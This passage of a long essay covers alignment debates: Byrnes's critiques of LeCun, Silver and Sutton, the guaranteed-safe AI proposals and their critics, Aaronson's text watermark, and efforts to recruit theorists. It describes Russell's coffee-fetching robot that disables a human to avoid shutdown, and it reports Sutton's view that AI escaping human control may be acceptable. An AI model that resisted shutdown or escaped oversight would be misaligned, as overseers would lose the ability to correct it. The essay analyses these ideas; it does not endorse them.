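Byrnes invited LeCun to say whether he thought the problem was worth working on, but LeCun does not seem to have answered. He has mostly repeated his general position, which Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises as AI that pursues set objectives within built-in guardrails. Silver does not seem to have replied either. Sutton answered on X within about a day, and Byrnes responded there and updated his post with links to both replies.

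Sutton also disagrees about the aim. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at a Toronto conference in 2023 that giving advanced AI autonomy may one day be desirable and even necessary. On that view, an agent that escapes human control is not necessarily a failure. Sutton has also asked why people fear machines that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes answered that Sutton reasons in detail about such machines in his paper, and could reason about their motives in the same way.

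All three scientists have since found investors. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and started AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes the company's promise of "controllable and safe" systems. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it was starting with fundamental research and would not have a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* described new papers from LeCun's circle that supported the theory behind JEPA but found current models still brittle.

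Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, The Decoder reported in January 2026 (*Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). By September the company was worth $5 billion and had six more cofounders, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

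Silver's new plan makes Byrnes's objection more serious. Byrnes had said that the main reason to trust current chatbots to be kind is that they imitate human data. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an account by the investor Sequoia Capital, says the company uses no human data.

### The comment that a moderator moved

The forums had discussed LeCun before. In 2019, after he co-wrote a Scientific American article arguing that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, he debated the point online with Russell, Bengio and others. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 5% chance that a human will switch the robot off first, its expected reward is 0.95 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it disables the human. The robot therefore does best by disabling the human, and it needs no emotions or love of power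 to work this out. LeCun expected people to build in safeguards. Russell compared this reply to denying that 2 + 2 is 4 because one of the twos might have been a 3, since it changed the example's assumptions without refuting its reasoning.

Russell was right about his example, but designers could change it, as LeCun said. They disagreed about whether designers would know which changes to make, and LeCun and Byrnes later disagreed about the same thing.

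LeCun was Facebook's chief AI scientist and had recently won the Turing Award. A user reposted the debate on the forums, where one commenter asked whether someone could make a book about metaphors mandatory reading for "these people", and took comfort that anyone "stupid enough to be arguing that way" might not be smart enough to build anything dangerous.

A moderator removed the comment from the Alignment Forum, leaving it only on LessWrong. The moderator thought there might be a valid objection behind the scorn, that the problem required a different style of reasoning. But the moderator said that explaining this to someone who doesn't already agree is much harder than making a quick remark that scores points for one's own side. The moderator wanted the Alignment Forum to be useful to everyone whose work mattered to alignment, and also suggested a separate place for discussing the obstacles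 to CIRL.

The commenter agreed and said they hadn't meant to post there. Another reader supported the decision but admitted to "screaming internally" at the debate. A third thought Bengio had made good points and kept the peace, while Russell, whose views were closest to the forum's, had made jokes that could have derailed the discussion.

*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* (2023) shared LeCun's slides on the EA Forum. One commenter wrote that he talked as if he were "simply too stupid to understand" the concerns, and pointed to his more than 300,000 citations as proof that he wasn't. The citations did not lead to a more careful reading of his argument. The thread shows the habit of dismissal that critics complain about, and also someone trying to correct it. The correction was limited, since the comment stayed visible on the larger site, and it did not end the habit.

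### How the critics did on the five tests

Byrnes addressed LeCun's text closely, reproducing every relevant passage, but he was less careful with Silver and Sutton. He quoted their account of rewards and an interview in which Silver used the paperclip example, but not the page where they discuss risks and admit that alignment may be imperfect. His arguments answer most of that page, but his post could make Silver and Sutton seem more complacent than they were.

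His objections were specific. He offered to find the flaw in any reward function Silver and Sutton wrote down, so a single function that survived close inspection would count against him. Some of his readers discussed LeCun's psychology instead. One suggested that LeCun ignored alignment "for emotional reasons", which left LeCun with only a claim about his feelings to answer.

All three scientists had a chance to reply. Sutton did, and Byrnes responded. LeCun and Silver don't seem to have replied, so the third test is unresolved for them.

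Few people have tried the safety ideas. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) attempted to repair LeCun's design, partly by adding a module called an altruism controller. It also suggested that the world model might have to stay almost unchanged for five years at a time so that people could keep up with it, which would give up much of the fast learning that LeCun wanted. The proposal is a serious attempt to help, but it is theoretical. Investors have put huge sums into the three scientists' companies, yet nobody seems to have published a complete intrinsic cost, or a reward function for Silver and Sutton's agents, and tested whether it produces concern for people.

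On the fifth test, the scientists' eminence counted against them in one respect. Byrnes wrote that Silver and Sutton could easily have noticed the flaws, some of which were well known by 2011, and he took their failure to do so as a strong sign that they were "not actually trying". He would have had less reason to say that about a beginner with the same plan. But he also called Silver and Sutton unusually well placed to solve the problem and asked them to work on it.

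Byrnes probably benefited from the fame of his targets too. He says his reply to LeCun mostly repeated his 2022 series in LeCun's terminology. The chapter of that series on the same problem has 55 points on LessWrong, while his reply to Silver and Sutton has 116. Scores from different years are hard to compare, and a chapter in the middle of a long series will always have fewer readers, but more people seem to have noticed the argument once it had famous names in the title.

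## Mathematical safety guarantees backed by famous names

In September 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI should run only after a computer has checked a proof that it is safe. They wanted proofs about what the finished system could do, whereas the theorem that comes with Bengio's Scientist AI is about how training is likely to turn out. In May 2024 they joined Bengio, Stuart Russell and thirteen others in a broader proposal. Its first author, David Dalrymple, is better known inside the alignment community than outside it, so anyone who rejected the proposal was rejecting an insider's plan as well as the famous scientists'.

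### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, rely on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. One program of only 300 lines can check any proof in standard mathematics. Even a superintelligent machine can't prove something false, so people could safely use the work of an AI system they didn't trust, as long as the work came with a proof of the right statement.

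Tegmark and Omohundro's main tool is proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1998. Someone has to discover a method for the task, specify what the code must do, write the code, and prove that it meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to control the specification, with help from AI, and expect AI to do most of the rest. They doubt that the finished code will usually be a neural network, because networks are too messy to verify. Instead, AI would work out what a network had learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program. In his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example in which an automated method turned a network that added numbers into a short program. His team then proved that the program added all numbers correctly, including those the network had not been trained on.

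The plan also needs hardware that won't run code without a proof. Drones and DNA synthesis machines would not operate until secure chips inside them had checked that the action was safe. The paper is subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Tegmark said in his talk that AGI should be illegal without provable, or at least quantitative, limits on its risk.

### A heater, a tank and a verifier

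Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also accept guarantees that fall short of certainty. Their approach has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. It produces either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm, and other people can check the result.

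Suppose an AI system controls the heater in a chemical tank that is at 40°C. According to the world model, each minute of heating raises the temperature by 1 to 3 degrees, and the tank never warms up while the heater is off. The specification requires the temperature to stay at or below 50°C for the next ten minutes. If the AI system proposes four minutes of heating, the verifier calculates that the tank could reach 52°C and rejects the plan, even though 48°C is more likely. It approves three minutes, because the tank can't get hotter than 49°C. The verifier can do this without information about how the AI system chose its plan.

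But an impurity might start a reaction that heats the tank by itself. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such errors in a footnote. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million per minute, a ten-minute plan is at least 99.999% likely to be safe. Over a year of continuous operation, the guarantee falls to about 59%. Someone has to estimate ε from experience with real tanks, because the proof doesn't supply it.

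Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees because testing can miss dangerous behaviour, especially when someone is trying to provoke it. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

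"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide. The lowest-ranked useful world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and one of the highest is a model verified against the laws of physics. The highest specification would encode everything people might want in every situation. The proposal therefore ranges from ordinary engineering to things that may never be possible, so supporters and critics could easily talk about different versions of it.

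### Proofs about models and facts about the world

Dickson (2024) made the main criticism on the forums in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has an adequate symbolic description of the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

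Dickson thought biology would be much harder. He wrote that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to people would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which the researchers had chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. He expected AI to help with proofs, but not to provide the missing models and measurements until it was already superintelligent, which would be too late. He added that even a correct proof about a DNA synthesis machine would not show that a particular machine was built as the proof described.

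Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, turned down an invitation to co-author the 2024 paper. He said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that the proposal only moved the problem, because its supporters would still have to convince him that the world model matched the world. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He thought proving that DNA was safe for humans would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

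A commenter on Dickson's post explained why some guarantees are much harder to prove than others. Proving that a program resists attack means proving what that program will do, and its designers can make this easier by writing it carefully. But to prove that the program will never damage anything else, someone would have to describe everything else. For example, the program might send a series of innocent-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in a database on the other side of the world, and no proof could rule that out without a description of the database.

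### Omohundro's replies

In a long reply to Dickson, Omohundro said he had something simpler in mind for DNA. A synthesis machine could require a digital signature from an organisation that had judged the sequence safe, and the proof would show only that nobody could make the machine accept an unsigned sequence. This is much more realistic, but experts would still have to decide which sequences were safe. He and Tegmark had also made the stronger claim that Dickson attributed to them, writing that AI for biochemical design would make only designs that were "provably safe for humans".

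Omohundro also denied that a proof requires a complete simulation. For example, the total energy of a weight on an ideal spring stays constant, which limits how far the weight can move, so nobody has to calculate its path to prove that limit. A commenter replied that such a shortcut was very unlikely to exist for a complex mind built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems would be hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still prove that the systems stayed within limits.

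He then pointed out that engineers build reliable bridges by following precise rules, and that a computer could check whether a design obeys them. Another commenter objected that those rules work because the engineers want the bridge to stand, and that an AI system trying to make it fall could search for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses. Omohundro conceded that today's engineering rules probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries. This is a serious concession, since he and Tegmark wanted proofs because they expected such adversaries.

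The best counterexample to Dickson's scepticism was ACAS X, a collision-warning system for aircraft that researchers formally verified in 2015. But a reader who looked up the work found that the proof covered only part of the problem and assumed that the planes followed the system's advice and had no mechanical faults. Proofs can evidently be useful for physical machines in a narrow setting, but someone has to be confident in the assumptions.

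Dickson had also claimed that most advocates wanted to guarantee a failure rate of 0%. Agustin Martinez Suñe called this inaccurate or unfair, because the 2024 paper allows limits on the probability of failure. Dickson replied that Tegmark and Omohundro had written in absolute terms, and that even a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would be unacceptable. Martinez Suñe was right about the 2024 paper, but Dickson's reply matters more, because a very low limit on the risk is believable only if the chance of an error in the world model is just as low.

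### Models that are cautious enough to be right

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the co-authors, gives the fullest defence. It argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as the truth always falls within its limits. In the tank example, the verifier didn't need the exact heating rate, only an upper limit of 3 degrees a minute. For the same reason, the model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions.

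The post also recommends monitoring the system as it runs. If the tank heated faster than the model allowed, a simpler and more cautious controller would take over. The verifier would then only have to prove that the AI system never put the tank in a state from which the backup couldn't recover. The co-author added that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes people write them down.

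A critic replied that monitoring was an excellent idea but would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That seems too harsh, since engineers routinely build backups for things they have good reason to trust. The critic's better point was that it was "risible" to claim that anyone could build a model both conservative enough to be right and precise enough to be useful. A model that predicted only that the tank would heat up by 0 to 100 degrees a minute would almost certainly be right, but the verifier would then reject any heating.

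Human behaviour is the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could list a range of things each person might do, without predicting which. A commenter asked how anyone would do this for human psychology, or write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting it. For a chatbot, a list of every reaction a reader might have would probably include a harmful one to almost any message. Nobody seems to have published a model that solves this problem.

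Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system capable of carrying out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. But a model inside a neural network could be accurate even if people can't read or check it.

A verifier may have to be too cautious even when checking software. If *x* is between 0 and 1, *x* − *x* is always 0. But a simple method that tracks only the highest and lowest possible values treats the two *x*s as unrelated and gives a range of −1 to 1. In a large neural network, such errors can build up until the ranges exclude almost nothing. Omohundro, who gave this example himself, noted that better methods track how values are related. He also preferred to have the network write a simpler program with a proof, rather than verify the network itself. Another commenter thought requiring this for every dangerous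 use would be "cripplingly uncompetitive".

### A bet on an unpickable lock

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) listed 14 projects that could advance the approach, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this a "beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet against it. One of the 2024 paper's other co-authors accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

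Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a verified lock design that rules out mechanical picking and made at least three copies of the lock. If someone has, experts who can see the design have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Hatfield-Dodds needed about a 91% chance of winning to break even, compared with about 9% for the co-author. The co-author later said their estimate of their own chances had fallen below 10% because they had expected at least one relevant project to have started by then. No such lock is known, with a few weeks left before the 2026 deadline.

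While the two were agreeing on terms, other readers asked what counts as picking a lock. Someone might build a key-shaped device with sensors and adjustable teeth, which a proof about ordinary lockpicks wouldn't cover. A reader replied that defining this was a large part of the challenge. The same is true of "harm", which is much harder to define.

Omohundro declined to bet. He said he was arguing that these projects should happen, not predicting that they would.

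### Safeguarded AI and the arrival of cheap proofs

The largest known attempt to develop the approach is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It was meant to develop tools for building models and proofs, and to use machine learning to create a general-purpose version of the whole process. ARIA cancelled the machine learning part before choosing a team, a decision it discussed in an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025). A colleague had asked what would happen if they just stopped, and the programme's director quickly agreed.

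ARIA kept the work on tools and expanded it from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware generally. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA attributes the change to rapid progress in AI and says the programme will apply these tools to cybersecurity. Dalrymple has moved to an advisory role. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes "fleets of AI agents" producing software and other work with machine-checked proofs.

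ARIA moved towards the area where the critics had the fewest objections, though it did not say they had persuaded it. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favoured using AI to write verified software. One commenter on the co-author's defence thought much of the plan was close to vaporware but that the part about software security was worth saving.

Omohundro had cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026. They were right, and AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of new research results. This removes the main practical obstacle. Tegmark and Omohundro had called the effort behind seL4, a small verified operating system, "gargantuan", and they needed AI to do such work quickly and at scale.

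AI can now write the controller and prove that it obeys the model, but it helps much less with the tank itself. Someone still has to know that the tank never heats up by more than 3 degrees a minute. AI may help by running experiments or suggesting what the model has left out, but a proof can't show that nothing is missing. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs long before it solved the modelling problem.

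Making proofs easier to produce also makes the specification more important, because people may stop reading the code and rely on the proof. A commenter who had worked in cryptography warned that even after decades of practice, experts in that field still find mistakes in security proofs or discover that they proved the wrong thing. The software that checks the proofs could also have faults. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* is a public wager between two colleagues about Lean, a widely used proof checker.

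### Whether the critics cared who the authors were

Critics were hardest on the most extreme claims, which Tegmark and Omohundro made by themselves, about the only path to control and about provably safe DNA. When the two men joined a group that included Dalrymple, critics made the same objection about world models to the whole group. They don't seem to have singled out Bengio or Russell for hostility or respect. Hatfield-Dodds said he respected the authors and supported the research as one approach among several, but disagreed with many of the paper's central claims. This suggests that the critics were responding to what the papers said.

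The names did affect how other people heard about the proposal. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode with co-authors Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, the Cognitive Revolution podcast introduced the paper as the work of "intellectual giants" and named Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro.

Dickson quoted both papers repeatedly, so the commenter who accused him of not engaging with the 2024 proposal at all was exaggerating. But he often treated it as a restatement of the 2023 one and gave too little attention to its weaker guarantees. His objections were specific enough that someone could answer them by producing a useful model of the kind he thought impossible, and the lock bet set a deadline for one such claim.

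The authors got a much better chance to reply than Cohen did. Omohundro wrote thousands of words under Dickson's post, Dickson answered Martinez Suñe point by point, and the co-author's long defence drew further replies. Omohundro was still disappointed and said he was "a little bit shocked" by how little curiosity and creativity he saw, although several of his critics had proposed cases for him to work through, including the database and the bridge.

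ARIA's programme gave the idea far more support than most alignment proposals get. But the part that would have tested the whole process never began because ARIA cancelled it, and work on the lock apparently never began either. People have therefore tested the proofs much more than the combination of proof and world model that makes the proposal distinctive.

*High impact careers in formal verification*, an earlier EA Forum post by a less famous author, discussed whether anyone could define safe AI precisely enough for a computer to use the definition. Formal verification would help only if someone could, and hardly anyone expected that. The post is an imperfect comparison because it was about choosing a career and didn't promise guaranteed safety, but it described much the same obstacle years before Tegmark, Bengio or Russell put their names to the idea of guaranteed safety.

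## Whether famous mathematicians should be recruited

Bengio, Russell and Tegmark brought their own proposals to the alignment community. Some of its members have also wanted to recruit eminent people, especially mathematicians, who had shown little interest in the subject. *Recruit the World's best for AGI Alignment*, a post on the EA Forum, suggested offering about $5 million for a year's work to people such as Gennady Korotkevich, a champion competitive programmer, or Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The offer might be open to every Fields medallist, or to anyone a panel of leading safety researchers wanted on their dream team.

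### Yudkowsky's objection to "legible geniuses"

In June 2022 Yudkowsky rejected this kind of plan, using the same figure, in point 40 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 43-point argument that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. He gave three reasons not to expect great alignment work from "legible geniuses", meaning people whose achievements others can easily recognise. They made their names in fields where it soon becomes clear whether a result is good, and they might not do as well without that feedback. They chose fields where their genius would be easy to see, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. And whatever ability alignment requires is rare, so they probably lack it.

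The point about rarity applies to everyone, and a rare ability could still be more common among great mathematicians than among other people. The point about choosing a field is also weak, because people often choose one very young, simply because they enjoy it. Yudkowsky himself wrote that in a world likely to survive, half the people going into string theory would have moved into alignment and made real progress. He evidently thought such talent could be useful if it arrived early and by choice. The remaining argument, about feedback, is a good one. A mathematician can usually discover a mistake in a proof, but someone with a mistaken theory of superintelligence might not discover it until it was too late.

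Yudkowsky conceded that "real high-powered talents" had a better chance than a random person, especially if they were in their 20s, genuinely interested and well read. But he had slightly more hope in promising large retroactive payments for good work. Funders would then not have to predict who will succeed, though somebody would still have to recognise success. Yudkowsky had written two points earlier that the field could not do this, and he thought funders could not either unless he supervised them closely.

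### The email to Terence Tao

Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI would "absolutely pay him" if Tao wanted to work on the problem, but that advisers always said money would not get people at that level to work on something that didn't interest them. The same month, a LessWrong user called P. quoted this remark in a draft email to Tao and gave readers until 23 June to argue against sending it. The draft also mentioned Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had said on a podcast that he would want Tao on a team he planned to assemble as human-level AI approached, although he hadn't quite told Tao the full plan.

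Most of the replies criticised the email. One reader found it pushy, as if people who were important to P. could give Tao orders. The same reader wanted it to link to the technical arguments among alignment researchers rather than to an introductory course. Another warned that Tao's blog already attracted cranks who told him how to spend his time. Others worried about using up his patience, or about encouraging forum members to pester famous people.

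P. explained that the email relied on Tao's trust in Hassabis's judgement. It was asking Tao to defer, and the readers who wanted technical arguments instead were applying LessWrong's own norm. One commenter, who thought experts would respond only to problems in their own field, offered some open questions about random matrices, a subject on which Tao has written a book. But somebody would first have to show that solving them would help with alignment.

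The reader who mentioned the cranks suspected that money sometimes works. Abhinav Kumar, who had helped solve the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, left a post at MIT for a hedge fund, and the Chinese company Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists. The reader didn't know how far money had motivated any of them. Eminent mathematicians do sometimes change employers, but these cases don't rebut Yudkowsky's argument about feedback, because a hedge fund soon learns whether an idea makes money.

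P. later added that someone with a much better chance of success would soon contact Tao. Another user asked for news, but nobody reported any. So although people had repeatedly discussed making Tao a serious offer, there is no known evidence of what he would say to one.

One commenter thought it would be more useful to approach young people who had done impressive technical work but were much less busy and famous. Another recommended Scott Aaronson, who already knew the rationalist community and had said on his blog that he might be willing to spend a year on alignment.

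### How Aaronson came to OpenAI

Aaronson had known about Yudkowsky's warnings since about 2005, but had kept his distance because he couldn't see what anyone could usefully do. As he recounted in *OpenAI!* (2022), readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He answered that money mattered less than having a technical question that somebody could answer and on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and asked if he was serious. In June, about two weeks after *AGI Ruin* appeared, Aaronson announced that he would spend a year at the company, though he ended up staying for two.

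Aaronson had changed his mind because systems such as GPT-3 made the danger seem less like science fiction, and because Paul Christiano had begun to build a mathematical theory of alignment. Christiano had left quantum computing for AI safety, so Aaronson was following his own former student.

Aaronson was 41 when he announced the move, and he still had a stack of papers to read and did not yet know which problems he would work on. He had the talent and interest on Yudkowsky's list of qualities, but lacked the youth and the background reading. Christiano, who had worked on safety part-time during his doctorate, fitted the description much better.

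Some people complained that Aaronson had waited until the subject was respectable. He agreed that he had, but said he could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades while mainstream science opposed it. He admitted that this argument might be self-serving. Others suspected that OpenAI only wanted to use his name. He couldn't prove them wrong, and said that people would have to judge him by his work.

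### A watermark for text

Aaronson's best-known project at OpenAI was a hidden signal that would let someone check whether ChatGPT had written an essay. A language model gives each possible next word a probability *p* and then picks one at random. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the last few words determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. The program then picks the word with the highest value of

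*r*^(1/*p*)

Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 0.8 and "large" a probability of 0.2, and the key gives them *r* values of 0.5 and 0.9. The formula gives about 0.42 for "big" and 0.59 for "large", so the program writes "large". Over many different contexts, the program still chooses words that have a probability of 0.2 exactly 20% of the time, so the text reads as it normally would. But someone with the key can calculate *r* for every word in the essay. The values average about 0.5 if a person wrote it, and more if the program did. Thoroughly rewording the essay destroys the signal.

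OpenAI never used the watermark, partly for fear of losing customers, as Aaronson explained in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* (2025). Google DeepMind has since introduced a very similar watermark called SynthID, but people had to apply for access to the tool that detects it.

Aaronson's watermarking scheme is an example of a theorist bringing useful skills to a new field. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, though, because researchers working on watermarking get excellent feedback. Aaronson could prove that the scheme leaves the probabilities unchanged, and engineers could measure how many words the detector needed. Watermarking also deals with people misusing AI, not with an AI system that nobody can control.

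### "Orthodox" and "Reform" alignment

In a lecture in November 2022, Aaronson said he felt "a little bit sheepish" about explaining AI safety after five months in the field. That month he also published *Reform AI Alignment*, an essay comparing the field to a religion with two branches. He wrote that the Orthodox branch follows Yudkowsky and MIRI and worries almost entirely about a deceptive AI that wants to destroy humanity, while the Reform branch, to which he belonged, worries at least as much about people using AI as a weapon. In his description, the Reform branch studies existing systems to find out which safety ideas work, and wants the support of the public and mainstream scientists.

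Daniel Kokotajlo, who defended the Orthodox side, replied in the comments to all eight of Aaronson's contrasts. He thought four were roughly right, if lopsided, and four were unfair. Aaronson had written, for example, that the Orthodox mostly fear an AI that goes from seeming harmless to plotting against humanity within hours or days. Kokotajlo answered that even Yudkowsky had often mentioned periods as long as six months. Aaronson had also written that the Orthodox wanted to repudiate the norms of mainstream science. Kokotajlo said they would love mainstream scientists to join them but doubted this would happen in time.

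Readers on LessWrong disagreed about the essay in *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment*. One called the religious labels "purely harmful" because they encouraged people to take sides. Another thought they poorly described an old disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky, while a third found them new and worthwhile. One reader said Aaronson believed AI would eventually become aligned, which he had not written. But the complaint about taking sides was fair, since he had compared groups of people more than examined their arguments. A commenter on his blog had hoped for more from a "brilliant, technical" mind and thought the essay read like a journalist's. Aaronson's reputation got him a careful reply from Kokotajlo, but it also raised readers' expectations.

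The most useful part of the exchange was about feedback. Kokotajlo asked how studying an image generator's failures could reveal which methods would work on an AI system trying to deceive people. In slides for a talk the following May, Aaronson (2023) said that scientists usually need either data or a clear mathematical theory, so that something outside themselves can show them when they are wrong. He thought alignment had had neither until very recently.

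Aaronson and Yudkowsky therefore agreed about what was missing. Aaronson concluded that researchers should start wherever they can make progress, but Yudkowsky thought the problems they can make progress on are mostly not the ones that will kill them. A famous theorist's success on the easier problems cannot settle this disagreement, because Yudkowsky would have expected it.

### What Aaronson thought afterwards

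By May 2024, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the two people who had recruited Aaronson, had resigned from OpenAI, and the company was breaking up their team. Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he had mostly avoided AI safety for 15 years and that this "now seems like a huge mistake". He had found some problems worth working on, including a kind that arises both in understanding neural networks and in testing early quantum computers.

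But he also told a reader that suggestions of the form "formalize X" were very common, while good problems that somebody had already formalised were much rarer. Similarly, someone at MIRI reportedly told a forum user who wanted to hire mathematicians that AI safety had no good, well-defined mathematical questions for them to work on. If so, alignment may need people who can turn vague worries into precise problems more than it needs people who can solve such problems.

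Aaronson now runs a research group on theory and alignment in Austin. *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025) advertises positions there for doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows, supported by a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving. The group also offers to work on theoretical problems that other alignment researchers bring to it. Aaronson expects theory to play a smaller role than experiment, but he remembers Sutskever and others arguing that when safety is at stake, it isn't enough that something worked when tried.

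### Governments and nonprofits recruit theorists

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a fund, the Alignment Project. Geoffrey Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, told mathematicians and programmers that a core aim was to get more theorists working on safety, including people who had never done so. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, AISI deliberately favoured areas that the organisers thought the AI safety community underrated.

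One of these was computational complexity theory, Aaronson's own field, which studies how much computation different problems require. Its best-known results include proofs that a weak computer can check the claims of a much more powerful one by asking it a series of well-chosen questions. People who want to supervise an AI system cleverer than themselves have a similar problem. The Alignment Project also hoped that theorists would find new concepts that made the subject easier, as the concept of entropy did for information theory. UK AISI's website lists Shafi Goldwasser, who shared a Turing Award for her work on cryptography, among the fund's advisers.

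UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funding totals £27 million, or about £450,000 per project on average, far less than $5 million per genius. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will study rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein, a string theorist at Stanford, is working with her colleague Surya Ganguli on a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers could better predict what kind of system training will produce.

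At least one string theorist has therefore done what Yudkowsky wished half of them would do. But there is no known public assessment of the 60 projects, and it would be early for one. The institute had planned to open another round in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

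Irving has since helped to found Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 and hopes to raise an initial $100–150 million. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. They argue that theorists can provide reasons to expect good behaviour in situations nobody has tested, but admit that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their most advanced models.

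Recruiting great problem-solvers may also matter less than it did in 2022. In 2008 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. In 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that an AI system had proved it, completing the proof by the third day. Resolution's founders think the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that the best human researchers still had better judgement than AI about which theorems are worth proving. A prize for solving a famous problem is only indirect evidence of that judgement.

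### How to find out whether talent transfers

Christiano is still the best evidence that theoretical talent can transfer. He trained in complexity theory and quantum computing, then led early work on training AI systems from human ratings, a method companies later used for chatbots. But he switched when he was young and not yet famous, so his career supports Yudkowsky's concession but is little evidence about whether to pay Fields medallists. Aaronson's career is weaker evidence about paying people to switch, because he was already interested in alignment and said money was not his main motive, and someone who came only for the money might do much worse.

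The Alignment Project could provide a better test. Its organisers could record which applicants were eminent and which were new to alignment, and after a few years ask judges to grade the results without seeing names. Comparing eminent newcomers with less famous newcomers who received similar grants would help separate the effect of talent from the effect of experience in the field. Comparing funded projects with the 41 shortlisted projects that got no money would help show how much the grants mattered.

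Sixty projects are too few to show anything but a very large difference. Suppose half were by eminent newcomers, and 20% of these succeeded, compared with 10% of the rest. That would be six successes against three, which could easily happen by chance. A study would need about 200 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference.

The judges would also have to agree on what counts as success. Papers and citations would not persuade Yudkowsky, who thinks the field mostly rewards work on problems that are easy to publish. A fairer standard would be whether a result survives determined attempts to break it and changes how companies build their strongest systems. Judges who share his view of the problem should help set that standard before they see any results, because otherwise they could dismiss every success as work on the wrong problem.

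## What eminent scientists achieved with the public and governments

Eminent scientists have had little trouble getting a hearing outside the alignment community. Since 2023, Hinton, Bengio and Russell have testified to legislatures and briefed governments, and political leaders have quoted their warnings in speeches. It is much harder to tell what changed as a result, because the public and several governments had begun to pay attention to AI before these scientists spoke up, and company executives were often giving the same warnings.

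### Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement

In May 2023 Hinton announced that he had left Google, which he had joined ten years earlier when it bought his company for $44 million. Fortune (2023) reported that he told The New York Times he regretted his life's work because he could not see how to stop bad actors from misusing it. He didn't blame Google, and wrote on Twitter that he had left to talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

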